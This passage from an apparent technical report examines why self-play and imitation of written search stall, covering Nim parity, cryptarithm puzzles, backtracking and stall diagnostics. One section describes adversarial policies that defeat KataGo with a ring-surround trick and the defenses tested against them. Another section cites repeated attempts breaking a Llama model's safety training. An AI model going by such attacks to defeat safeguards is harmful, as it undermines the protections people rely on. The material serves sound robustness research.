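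In the second, they gave each player separate heaps to take from. The best strategy is then to take one counter per turn, to make one's own supply last as long as possible. The program learned this within ten rounds, which rules out a basic fault in it. But the new game is also easier because the best move is nearly the same in every position. The result therefore does not show that parity in particular was the obstacle.

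Too little training is another possible cause. If each of about 500 rounds used 100 games, as the description suggests, and the games were about as long as random ones, each five-heap position came up about 130 times on average and each seven-heap position about once. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games for chess. Zhou and Riis found that adding recurrent layers made training unstable, and they did not try other kinds of network or newer search methods. They say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero-style programs cannot master Nim.

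#### Wrong labels

Wrong labels may also contribute to the difficulty. In self-play, the label for a position is the result of the game, and weak players often lose from winning positions. Zhou and Riis isolated this effect by training a recurrent network on plain parity with deliberately wrong labels. They reduced the share of wrong labels as the network improved, as would happen in successful self-play, and allowed up to 7.5 million training steps. On strings of 20 bits, the network reached 95% accuracy even when 45% of the labels started out wrong. On strings of 100 bits, it failed when more than 5% of the labels started out wrong.

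If 5% of labels are wrong at random, the correlation between labels and true answers is still 0.9. With 45% wrong, it is 0.1. So a tenth of the signal was enough at length 20, while the network needed nearly all of it at length 100. Some of the longer runs failed even with perfect labels, so learning was already fragile without noise.

Kong and colleagues measured how often self-play labels a lost position as a win. In Connect Four, 14% of the positions that a solver marked as lost ended in a win for the player who should have lost. In Chomp, an impartial game like Nim, the figures were 3% and 4% on two rectangular boards. These percentages come from trained programs and exclude winning positions that ended in a loss, so the total number of wrong labels is higher.

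Correct labels alone may not be enough for a model to learn the rule. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) used Nim games with 5 to 15 heaps, labeled with the optimal moves, to compare models trained on data of different complexity. Most of the models predicted the optimal move less than 20% of the time. Even 20% would beat guessing, since such boards often start with dozens of legal moves, but a model that had learned the rule would score far higher.

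### What makes parity learnable

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the training data include simple cases. Zhou and Riis describe a test, proposed by OpenAI, that uses two sets of 100,000 random strings. A recurrent network failed to learn parity when every string had 50 bits, but succeeded when the lengths varied from 1 to 50. The parity of a one-bit string is the bit itself, so these strings give gradient descent a useful gradient. Once the network handles short strings, each extra bit requires only one more step of the same kind.

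Strings that are mostly zeros help for the same reason. If a string contains at most one 1, its parity is 1 exactly when that 1 is present, so every bit correlates with the answer. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) proves that training on sparse strings first and then on the full mixture is more efficient than training on the mixture throughout. Nim should provide some sparse examples without a designed curriculum, since every game ends with a nearly empty board.

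Learning is also easier when the answer depends on only a few of the bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) finds that ordinary training learns such sparse parities in about the time it takes to try every subset. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 subsets of three, few enough to try easily, but 126 trillion subsets of 25. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) proves that a wider network can make up for fewer examples on these problems, and more examples can make up for a narrower network.

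#### Giving the network an intermediate step

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024), by one of the Nim study's two investigators, is the closest thing to a reply to that study. It gives the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player has just left [1, 3, 5, 7], which has a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent cuts the 7 to 4. Because the old nim-sum was zero, the new one depends only on the heap that changed, so finding it takes a comparison of two numbers instead of a parity over the whole board. The binary XOR of 7 and 4 is 3, so the right reply is to remove the heap of 3, which leaves [1, 5, 4] and a nim-sum of zero.

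Riis trained networks on a million correct examples of Nim with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. A network given both the previous and current positions learned to restore the nim-sum to zero, while one given only the current position did badly. Wrong labels cannot explain the difference, because the labels were correct in both cases. Using the previous position works only if its nim-sum was zero, so it doesn't help a player find the first winning move from an arbitrary position.

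A second method reads the heaps one at a time and keeps a running nim-sum. Each step combines only two small numbers, and the number of steps grows with the number of heaps. Riis proves that a simple recurrent network can play perfectly this way, but does not train one. A language model that writes down the running nim-sum after each heap would do the same calculation in its chain of thought.

Riis also proves that a restricted class of shallow networks cannot play perfect Nim from a single position on boards of every size. The class excludes general threshold gates, which ordinary networks can imitate and which can compute parity in a fixed number of layers. The theorem therefore does not explain why an ordinary network fails. Riis presents it as a guide to design and does not claim that self-play would discover any of these solutions.

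Showing the program earlier positions does not help in every impartial game. When Kong and colleagues tried it in Chomp, where a move removes a whole block of squares, the share of best moves fell from 60.9% to 48.3% on a 9×10 board and barely changed on 10×11. The ordinary program played the recorded games perfectly on the square 9×9 and 10×10 boards, which have a simple strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The rectangular boards have no such simple strategy, and the program's first move on them was usually a mistake.

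These results support a narrower conclusion than Zhou and Riis draw. Networks consistently fail to learn to compute a long parity in one pass when trained on full-length examples. The same networks can learn it from shorter examples or intermediate steps, so the stall depends on what the loop gives the network to train on. The seven-heap result is weak evidence about larger systems, because the program was small and trained on little data.

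### Winning play and correct play

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A *champion* gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent. An *expert* finds a best move in every legal position. The board [2, 1, 1, …, 1], with a hundred heaps of 1, shows the difference. The winning first move removes the heap of 2, and every move after that takes one whole heap, so neither player has a real choice. A program can therefore become a champion on this board by memorizing one move, but to be an expert it must solve a parity problem, because it has to know whether to take one or two from the first heap when any number of the others are already gone.

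Expert iteration trains mostly on positions reached in its own play, so it favors champions. The Chomp network described earlier, which learned from a solver's moves, looked like a champion on the 10×11 board but was not an expert.

Chess engines have similar gaps, though search often makes up for them. Zhou and Riis tested a version of Leela Chess Zero on a pawn position built to work like a small Nim game. The policy network assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But the value network estimated White's chances at 90.3% after the winning move and 18.4% after the losing one, and the search switched to the winning move after three evaluations.

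In a position from a game against Stockfish, the same engine missed a forced checkmate in five moves after more than a million evaluations. A conventional chess search would find it almost instantly. The policy had ranked the winning rook move second, with a probability of 16.5%, although Zhou and Riis describe it as blind to the right move. The error must therefore lie further along the line, in how the engine evaluated the replies and White's later moves. The position doesn't involve parity either. It is evidence of a blind spot that search could not repair, but only weak evidence about the cause.

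#### Attacks on Go programs

The strongest evidence that a program can win consistently and still make large errors comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that a program trained only to beat KataGo won more than 97% of its games against it at superhuman settings, though amateurs can beat the attacking program. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. The same attack worked without changes on other Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer.

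To tell whether a ring of stones in Go is safe, a player has to follow it all the way around. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned to judge groups by a local rule that fails on larger groups. As with parity, looking at only one part is misleading, but nobody has shown that the two problems have the same cause. Minsky and Papert's early book on neural networks singled out both parity and connectivity (whether a figure is all in one piece) as difficult.

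Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses, and trained new attackers against each one.

| Defense | Evaluations per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Extra training on hand-made ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, with a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
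| The same, with that attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| A transformer in place of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developers first defended against the attack by starting a small share of training games, initially 0.08%, from ring positions. The resulting network could beat the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then found a version of the attack with a larger ring. Another attacker beat a defended network in 91% of games, at 512 evaluations per move, by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. That attacker needed only 6% of the compute used to train the network.

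In the second defense, KataGo and an attacker took turns improving. Each new version of KataGo won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained against, but an attacker could defeat it again by slightly changing the shape of the ring. To human players, these variations look almost alike and are about equally easy to answer. The defense made attacks harder, as the 4% shows, but the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games when KataGo searched much more deeply.

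The third defense used a transformer to test whether the vulnerability came from convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighboring patches. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but it still lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it. The original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games.

Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem is self-play itself. Both sides share the same misjudgment, so neither attacks a ring, and the games never supply an example that would correct the error. In terms of the amortization gap, this is a coverage loss, and stronger search in the same loop does not remove it. Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as defending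 in the nine-round experiment.

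## Backtracking that cannot be imitated step by step

Intermediate steps can make a long parity learnable, but they don't always make search learnable. A program can solve a puzzle by trying options and undoing its mistakes, and a language model can be trained on a written account of the program's steps. For some puzzles, the trained model copies the style of these accounts but rarely finds a solution.

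### What a written-out search has to contain

In this small cryptarithm, each letter stands for a different digit, and AB is a two-digit number:

AB + AB = BC

A × B = C

Suppose A is 1. Then AB is between 10 and 19, its double is between 20 and 38, and B, the first digit of the double, must be 2 or 3. If B is 2, the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and C is 4, but 1 × 2 is not 4. If B is 3, the sum is 26, which does not begin with 3. So A is not 1. Suppose A is 2. Then B must be 4 or 5. If B is 5, the sum is 25 + 25 = 50 and C is 0, but 2 × 5 is not 0. If B is 4, the sum is 24 + 24 = 48, C is 8, and 2 × 4 = 8, as required.

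When B = 5 failed, the solver needed a record that A = 1 had been ruled out, that A = 2 had not, and that B = 4 was still to be tried with A = 2. A program keeps this record in memory. A language model has only the text it has written so far, so it must either restate the record as it goes or reconstruct it from its earlier attempts.

Someone who knows the answer would probably write less: "Let A = 2. Then B = 4, because 24 + 24 = 48, so C = 8. Check: 2 × 4 = 8." Every statement is true, but the only hard step is "Let A = 2", and the text gives no reason for choosing 2. A model trained on such text, or on the answers that Kim, Luo and colleagues' model wrote with the solution in view, learns to write "Let A =" followed by a digit, but not how to choose the digit.

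Long multiplication doesn't have this problem because it is a *forward derivation*, a sequence of steps that each follow from the earlier ones and reach the answer without guessing or backtracking. The written steps of a forward derivation contain everything the model needs to copy. When a task has no forward derivation, a solution that shows how the answer was found has to include the failed attempts.

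### Patel's nine kinds of puzzle

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) tested how well a model can learn solvers' written steps. The puzzles came from a Kaggle contest sponsored by Nvidia. Programs generated nine kinds of puzzle, and the same programs generated the hidden test. Contestants could submit only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the fixed 30-billion-weight model Nemotron-3-Nano. The model had to answer each puzzle within 7,680 tokens.

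Patel wrote a solver for each kind of puzzle, ran the solvers on new random puzzles to generate text describing their steps, and trained adapters on that text.

| Puzzle | Model before training | Solver | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | 95.9% | 100% | about 100% |
| Unit conversion | 74.5% | 100% | about 100% |
| Falling objects | 58.5% | 100% | about 100% |
| Substitution cipher | 30.6% | 100% | about 99% |
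| Equations with a hidden operation | 28.7% | 95.1% | 83% |
| Hidden rule on 8-bit strings | 8.0% | 98.9% | 67.8% |
| Cryptarithms | 0.3% | 71% | 1–7% |

The other two kinds are versions of the equations and cryptarithms in which the question uses an operator missing from the examples, so even the solver has to guess.

The substitution cipher can be solved by forward derivation, although it looks like a search problem. The solver finds a coded word that only one word in a fixed list of 77 can fit, fills in its letters everywhere, and repeats, without ever having to undo a letter.

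The cryptarithms are harder than the small one above. Symbols stand for the digits, the operator symbol stands for an unknown operation, such as addition or greatest common divisor, and some puzzles write their numbers backward. About a quarter of the puzzles have more than one answer that fits the examples, which accounts for most of the solver's failures. To see how many puzzles have a forward derivation, Patel wrote a program that starts with every digit possible for every symbol, crosses out whatever the equations rule out, and repeats until nothing changes. Even with the operations and the reading direction supplied, the program solved 1 of 659 puzzles.

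Patel tried eleven designs for the written solutions, including several that spelled out the backtracking, and none got the model above 7%. Reinforcement learning and STaR-style training did not help either, because the model almost never succeeded on real cryptarithms.

#### Correct arithmetic, wrong verdicts

Patel then checked 7,566 lines from 100 of the model's attempts. On lines that eliminate a candidate, the arithmetic was right 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of line. The line's verdict followed from that arithmetic only 16% to 51% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 57% as the upper end). In one attempt, the model needed a product ending in 4. It wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, then concluded on the same line that nothing matched and dropped the correct operation.

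According to Patel, the model learned "none matches, drop" as the usual way to end such a line, without learning the comparison that should decide it. The solver wrote the training text, so the phrase always came after numbers that really did not match. A single wrong verdict can permanently discard the right answer. The first false statement typically appeared around the 552nd token of an attempt.

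Patel also argues that the token limit did not cause the failure, because the share of attempts that hit the limit ranged from 1% to 87% across designs while accuracy stayed flat. But the limit may still have contributed in the designs that narrated the full search, which hit it on 64% to 72% of puzzles. In one round, 69% of attempts returned to a combination the model had already tried, and when the model did stop, it guessed, and was right one time in 31. An unpruned search would cover about 50 billion combinations of digits and operations. At fifty tokens per combination, the 7,680-token limit allows about 150. Good pruning removes most of the 50 billion, but the remaining search may still not fit.

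Training was also small in scale. Each run on written solutions used 719 to 3,695 examples and took 6 to 21 minutes, and each reinforcement learning run was capped at one dollar. The training loss fell almost to zero, so the model had nearly memorized its examples. Many more examples would have been harder to memorize, and the model might have had to learn the comparison.

#### Other models

Nemotron compresses much of what it has read into a fixed-size summary, and Patel first suspected that this design could not hold a growing record of attempts. Three models with other designs did no better after training on the same solutions: Llama-3.2-3B scored 1%, Qwen3.5-4B 4% and gpt-oss-20b 1%. The paper's abstract extends the result to 671 billion weights, but Patel only prompted the larger models, on 20 puzzles each, and did not train them. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, solved one.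 A 120-billion-weight Nemotron solved none and ran out of tokens every time, so its score doesn't show whether it could solve any with a higher token limit.

### Revealing the key

The best evidence in the study comes from an experiment that varied only the amount of search. Patel took 42 cryptarithms, put part or all of the key (which symbol stands for which digit) into the prompt, and retrained the model under each condition.

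| Part of the key in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Half | 0.048 |
| All | 0.571 |

With the whole key, the model solved 24 of the 42 puzzles, and with half of it, only 2. Half a key removes far more than half of the search. Ten unknown digits can go with ten symbols in 3.6 million ways and five with five in only 120, yet accuracy barely moved. Patel concludes that a forward derivation must cover the whole solution, because any search left over brings back the wrong verdicts. (The pre-test that Patel built on this idea comes up in the next section.)

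The conclusion is a little too strong. Even with the full key, the model still has to try candidates to find which operation each operator symbol stands for. It can work through a list of about thirty operations in order, without backtracking. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn to check a short list and that this model couldn't handle a tree of choices, but it doesn't show that all search has to be removed.

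These results all come from one author and one benchmark, with one training run per setting and small adapters. Patel could not train a frontier model at length. The tests allowed one answer per puzzle, although 32 attempts at each of 40 cryptarithms solved 12.5% of them. Another contestant used the same approach and reached the same overall score, 0.85. Patel cites this as independent support, but had tuned the training recipe toward that contestant's published one, so the agreement is weaker evidence.

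### Bit manipulation, taught two ways

In the contest's bit-manipulation puzzles, a hidden rule turns one eight-bit string into another. The rule combines up to three shifted or rotated copies of the input, and the model has to infer it from seven to ten examples. After training on Patel's hand-written solutions, the model scored about 5%, lower than before training. The solutions contained no copying or arithmetic errors, but they gave the rule without showing how to find it.

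Patel then took a version of the model that already solved 52.6% of these puzzles and trained it on its own correct attempts. After two rounds it solved 67.8%, and the share of attempts that ran out of tokens fell from 18.6% to 0.2%. The correct attempts are searches that the model can finish within the token limit, but they are mostly for easier rules, and accuracy on rules that combine three copies plateaued at about 50%.

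Another team in the same contest got a solver's search to transfer well, contrary to Patel's conclusion that only a model's own searches transfer. In *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for the same model under the same limits, and the adapted model solved 96.1% of 1,602 puzzles. Their solver alone reached 98.6%. On rules with three copies, the model reached 93.8%.

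In their method, the model first lists the 22 input values that could influence each output bit: the bit in the same place, and the bits that each possible shift or rotation would bring there. It then looks for two output bits that differ although their 22 values are nearly the same. At least one of the few values that differ must be the cause, which gives a clue such as "R5 or C3" (a right shift by five or a rotation by three). The model then searches for a small set of shifts and rotations that includes at least one from every clue, beginning with the one that appears in the most clues. It tabulates the examples using this set. If two rows have the same inputs but different outputs, the set is wrong, and the model goes back to try the next option.

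At every step, the training text restates the current set, the clues still unexplained and how often each option appears in them, so the state of the search is always written out. The search is also short. Of 1,574 puzzles, 1,295 needed no backtracking because the first choices were right. The model backtracked at least once on the other 279 and more than five times on 83. Nearly half of its 62 failures came from running out of tokens.

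Training scored the model's guesses and recoveries but not the text of the checks, as if an outside program had supplied it. No outside program could run in the contest, so it is unclear how the model learned to produce reliable checks, and the 96.1% would be weaker evidence if a program had helped with the test. If the result holds, it shows that a model can imitate a written search when good clues keep the tree small and the text keeps a record of the steps. Patel's cryptarithms met neither condition.

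### Replacing the search with a catalog

The contest's winning team did much better on cryptarithms by doing most of the search before training. According to Patel's account, they replaced the symbols in each equation with letters in order of first appearance, which leaves only the pattern of repeats. For example, if the operation is addition, the pattern AB + CC = CDD is enough to determine all four digits. C must be 1 because two two-digit numbers add up to less than 200, and the only solution to AB + 11 = 1DD is 89 + 11 = 100.

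There are at most 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, and the team considered 22 operations, so there are at most 220,000 possible equations. They fall into 4,205 patterns. The team listed the possible digits and operations for each pattern and trained the model until it had memorized the list. To solve a puzzle, the model recalls the candidates for each equation, starts from the equation with the fewest, and checks those candidates against the other equations.

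This entry scored 0.92, against a median of 0.85 among the 4,355 teams, and only one other team reached 0.90. It scored 91.6% on held-out puzzles, so it had not merely memorized the training puzzles. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* confirms the use of a catalog and reports that the second- and third-place teams also separated what the model memorizes from what it works out. It mentions another contestant who trained on the search itself, including its contradictions and backtracking, but gives no score for that attempt.

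Patel reads the winning entry as proof that models can learn to memorize and verify but not to search. However, the last stage of the winners' method is a small depth-first search that the model writes out. As in the bit puzzles, the model can do this because few options remain by the time it has to choose.

A catalog works here because the contest's equations all have the same small format. Three-digit numbers would raise the number of pairs from 10,000 to a million, and the catalog would grow about a hundredfold, much as chess endgame tables do with each added piece.

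### One long search or many short attempts

A model can also avoid keeping a record by writing many independent solutions from scratch and having a verifier pick a correct one. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared this with backtracking on CountDown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and on hard Sudoku puzzles with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

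For both Sudoku and CountDown, one small model was trained from scratch on the complete record of a depth-first search, including dead ends, and another only on the correct solutions. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long search and the other wrote many short answers, using the same total computation. The backtracking model did better at Sudoku but worse at CountDown.

The depth of the search explains much of this. A CountDown solution takes three operations, so starting over wastes little work. A model that fills each of 60 empty Sudoku cells correctly 90% of the time would complete the board in about one of every 560 attempts, so going back a few cells takes much less work than starting again.

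The CountDown model also learned the flaws of the search that generated its training text. That search solved only 57% of the puzzles and tried moves in a poor order, and the model made mistakes on the same puzzles. Larger models did no better, because the training text limited their performance. The text was also wordy. When Qin and colleagues left out the last step of each branch, so that the model had to work it out internally, the backtracking model roughly caught up with the model that doesn't backtrack.

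They then trained both CountDown models further with GRPO on the same puzzles. The backtracking model's solve rate rose to nearly 70%, well above that of the search it had learned from, and its search order became less like the one it had imitated. The other model solved over 40% of puzzles on its first attempt, but its answers became more alike, so extra attempts helped less. In this case, imitating a mediocre search was a good starting point for reinforcement learning. Patel's cryptarithm model could not improve this way because it had almost no successes to reinforce.

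#### Losing track, and knowing it

Models can fail at backtracking even when they reason well up to that point. In a case study in *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, attempted a Sudoku with 45 empty cells. With extended reasoning, it filled in 64% of the cells correctly, compared with 27% without it, but it lost track of the board when it had to undo a guess. This is one puzzle and one small model, but the failure resembles the loops in Patel's transcripts.

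Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, built a version of CountDown in which each step back writes out the full list of available numbers again. They trained a model with only 3 million weights on about a million of these traces, after seven million exploratory ones. By the end of a trace, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations could separate attempts that would succeed from those that would fail, with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

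But when Nwadike and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction associated with success, the model's reasoning did not consistently improve. A model can therefore contain information about a dead end that doesn't provide an easy way to change its next step. In Patel's transcripts, the evidence even appeared on the same line as the wrong verdict.

#### Searching larger graphs

Some of the difficulty may lie in how transformers learn to search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* examines models trained to find paths in a graph, a set of points joined by links. For each point, the models work out which others it can reach, and every layer extends these sets, so the number of points they can search grows exponentially with the number of layers. But training got harder as the graphs grew, and neither more weights nor a written chain of thought solved the problem. Since a suitable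 network exists, this looks like an optimization loss in the sense used earlier.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, also count the lack of built-in search among the main obstacles to learning from chains of thought. They propose a learner whose design includes depth-first search with backtracking, so it does not have to learn this by imitation.

### Distilling only part of a search

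If a full search is too much to imitate, a developer can try to export only its most useful results. Tiny Recursive Models are networks of about 7 million weights that solve grid puzzles by repeatedly revising the whole answer. *TRM-Planner* (Baek, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best answer often appears before the last revision. In a sample of 128 Sudokus, an earlier answer was better than the final one in 96% of cases.

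Their program runs a trained network on each training puzzle eight times, with random noise and up to 16 revisions, and uses the known solution to choose the best step. It stores the network's outputs at that step and trains a second copy of the network on those outputs and the correct answers. This search decides when to stop revising, and it adds no computation at test time. In ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the table, the model must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and gets two attempts.

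| Training | ARC-AGI-1 | Very hard Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 43.1% | 68.7% |
| Longer ordinary training | 45.1% | 77.7% |
| Copying the teacher's last step | 47.1% | 80.4% |
| Copying the teacher's best step | 48.1% | 82.8% |

The search for the best step adds 1.0 point on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.4 points on Sudoku. The rest of the gain comes from longer training and from having a teacher to copy. The student still revises its answer 16 times, so the method improves each revision but does not replace the repeated revision.

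Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, pass even less of the search to the language model. They trained MuZero-like programs on four small board games and had them run 50 simulations per move. From each search, they kept the chosen move, at most one alternative, and one likely reply by the opponent, and they replayed every line to check it against the rules. The language model never receives the tree, so it has no long record to maintain.

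They used these comparisons for self-distillation, putting them in the teacher's prompt but not the student's. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and the win rate on 15 unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%. Training the model to write out the comparisons directly raised the mathematics average to only 30.3, and the model made legal moves less often than before.

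Molfetta and colleagues ran a control experiment that changes how much of the result can be attributed to search. They repeated the training with moves from a simple rule-based program that does no search.

| Mathematics average | Before training | Rule-following teacher | Search teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
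| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

The smallest Qwen model gained 12.5 points, 9.8 of them without any search. It had no earlier training in following instructions, so it may have learned mostly how to work through a question and present an answer. Search added the remaining 2.7 points, and almost nothing in the other three cases.

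## How to detect a stall early

Patel tried eleven designs for the written cryptarithm solutions, but none got the model past 7%. A developer can usually detect a stall sooner, because each kind of break changes some number that takes little compute to measure. The table lists six tests, ordered roughly from least to most compute.

| Test | When to run it | Break it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's three questions | Before training | Imitation will copy the form of a search but not its logic |
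| Search cost at several problem sizes | Before and after one round | Search cost grows too fast with difficulty |
| Share of the gap between search and policy that training closes | Every round | The network cannot hold or learn what the search finds |
| Accuracy against known answers | Every round | The program beats its earlier versions without learning the rule |
| Accuracy in free generation | During training on written solutions | The model can continue a correct solution but not write one |
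| Share of problems with no success | During reinforcement learning | Search finds too few successes to learn from |

### Before training

Patel suggests three questions about a task. Answering them takes a solver, a set of problems with known solutions and a few dozen samples from the untrained model.

The developer writes a solver that never guesses, taking only steps forced by what it already knows, and checks whether it can solve a good share of the problems. It solved 1 in 659 cryptarithms.

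Does the hidden part of a problem share information with the visible part? In a cryptarithm, the hidden part is the digit *d* behind each symbol *s*. Their mutual information, summed over all pairs, is

Σ *p*(*d*, *s*) log [ *p*(*d*, *s*) / (*p*(*d*) *p*(*s*)) ].

This is zero if the symbol gives no information about the digit, and log 10, or 2.3 nats, if each symbol always stands for the same digit and all digits are equally common. Patel measured 0.021 nats. Randomly shuffling the pairs gave 0.022, so the measured value is sampling noise.

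One way to detect a stall early is to check whether the model attempts the right kind of move before training. On 50 cryptarithms, the base model got none right and ran out of tokens on 49.

The cryptarithms fail all three questions, and the four easiest kinds of puzzle pass easily. But Patel derived the questions after seeing the results on nine kinds of puzzle, and offers them as a hypothesis. Only the question about forward derivation was tested further, in the experiment that revealed the key. Patel also gives no threshold for a "good share".

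These questions can produce both false passes and false failures. The bit-manipulation puzzles pass the questions about forward derivation and the right kind of move, but a model trained on Patel's hand-written solutions scored about 5%. The cryptarithms fail every question, but the contest winners solved most of them by having the model memorize a catalog. Parity would fail the information question if a developer compared the answer with one bit at a time, although a simple forward derivation exists. The question about forward derivation therefore deserves the most weight, and a developer whose task fails should look for a catalog before dropping the task.

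### After one round

The next test requires one round of training and problems of several increasing sizes. At each size, the developer counts the tokens or simulations that the search uses per correct answer, before and after training the policy. Sampling until about 20 successes gives each count a standard error of about 22%. If the logarithm of the count rises linearly with size, the slope gives the factor by which the count grows at each step up in size.

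A lower line with the same slope means a one-time gain, like the gain from a more efficient program in the small model of a stall. A flatter line means the policy has lowered the effective branching factor, so the saving grows with size.

Using the line to predict larger sizes assumes that performance doesn't change abruptly. In Hex, results on small boards did predict results on larger ones. Jones found no sudden jumps in performance as boards or compute grew, but warned that this might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. But in Nim, the same program went from fairly good play with five heaps to nearly random play with seven.

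Small sizes can also distort the slope. The policy may have memorized them or may already solve almost all of them, so the compute needed to solve them cannot fall further while larger sizes still improve. The slope then looks flatter than it will be at larger sizes, so it is safer to leave out any size the policy nearly always solves.

### During training

#### How much of the gap each round closes

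Let the policy and the search take the same set of new problems before each round, with a fixed search budget, and let the policy take it again afterwards. These scores give φ, the share of the search's lead that the policy captured in the round:

φ = (policy after − policy before) / (search before − policy before).

If φ falls while the gap stays wide, the search still finds better answers but the network is not absorbing them. If the network also scores much higher on training problems than on new ones, this points to a coverage loss, as in Yue and colleagues' run. If φ stays high while the gap shrinks, the network has little left to learn from the search, which can happen at any level of play. A wide gap alone is not a warning sign, since KataGo improved steadily with one.

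φ is a ratio of two noisy differences. On 400 problems, with scores around 35%, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a gain of two points may be nothing.

#### Known answers as well as wins

A program trained by self-play can win more and more games while both sides share the same mistake. Developers should therefore also compare the raw policy and value network with a solver, on positions small enough to solve, and with a trivial rule. On five-heap Nim, a value network that was 90% accurate did no better than always answering "win". Comparison with a solver can be too strict, since some of AlphaZero's Connect Four moves that didn't match the solver's still won, only more slowly.

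#### Free generation as well as training loss

The training loss measures how well a model predicts each token when all the earlier tokens are correct. In use, the model has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. In Patel's fourteen cryptarithm training runs, the loss fell to its floor while accuracy on new puzzles hardly improved. In one run, the loss fell from 0.146 at step 35 to about 0.001.

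Patel also found a more extreme mismatch on other puzzles, where some solutions opened with words that the base model does not normally use. The trained model predicted these solutions with 92% to 95% accuracy when given the preceding text, but never started one on its own. Its habitual first token was 15 to 16 nats more likely, a factor of millions. A low score in free generation therefore does not always mean that the model has failed to learn the procedure, and the developer should read some transcripts before deciding that it has. If the opening is the problem, rewriting it in the model's usual style is an easy fix.

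#### Problems with no success

During reinforcement learning, the developer can count the problems on which all attempts in a group fail and those on which all succeed. GRPO learns nothing from either kind. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports a higher final score from leaving such groups out of the loss, and a still higher one from retiring problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

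A growing share of failed groups means that successes are running out, but it does not show that the problems are impossible. If a problem has a 17% success rate, sixteen attempts at it will all fail about 5% of the time.

Pass@1 can mislead as well. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Pass@1 also rose on AIME 2024, but pass@1024 fell. Detecting whether the model is gaining or losing rare solutions requires testing it with many attempts per problem, which takes too much compute to do often.

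### How many attempts a rare success needs

A problem with success rate *p* needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of a success, three times the average needed for a first success. If a problem has failed *k* times in a row, *p* is probably below 3/*k*. One unsolved problem gives only this upper bound, but a set of problems allows a better estimate.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially with *k*. Across a set of problems, researchers had found a much slower decline. Minus the logarithm of pass@k, which is close to the unsolved share once most problems are solved, falls as a power law, *a*·*k*^(−*b*). In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues attribute the difference to a few problems with extremely small *p*, which make up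 most of what remains unsolved when *k* is large. They proved that the power law appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*^(*b*−1).

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the unsolved share is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 1/(*k* + 1), so *b* = 1. Halving the unsolved share then takes twice as many attempts, compared with about ten times as many when *b* = 0.3. If a set has no very hard problems, its unsolved share doesn't follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeated attempts eventually broke the safety training of one Llama model on every prompt, and the attack success rate rose faster than any power law.

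The usual way to estimate *b* is to fit a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list problems with this method: the points all come from the same samples, they differ in accuracy, and the true slope may appear only at large *k*. If the unsolved share is 0.9/*k* + 0.05/*k*^0.1, a line through the values at *k* = 1 and *k* = 10 predicts that 0.24% of problems will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.6%, about eleven times as high.

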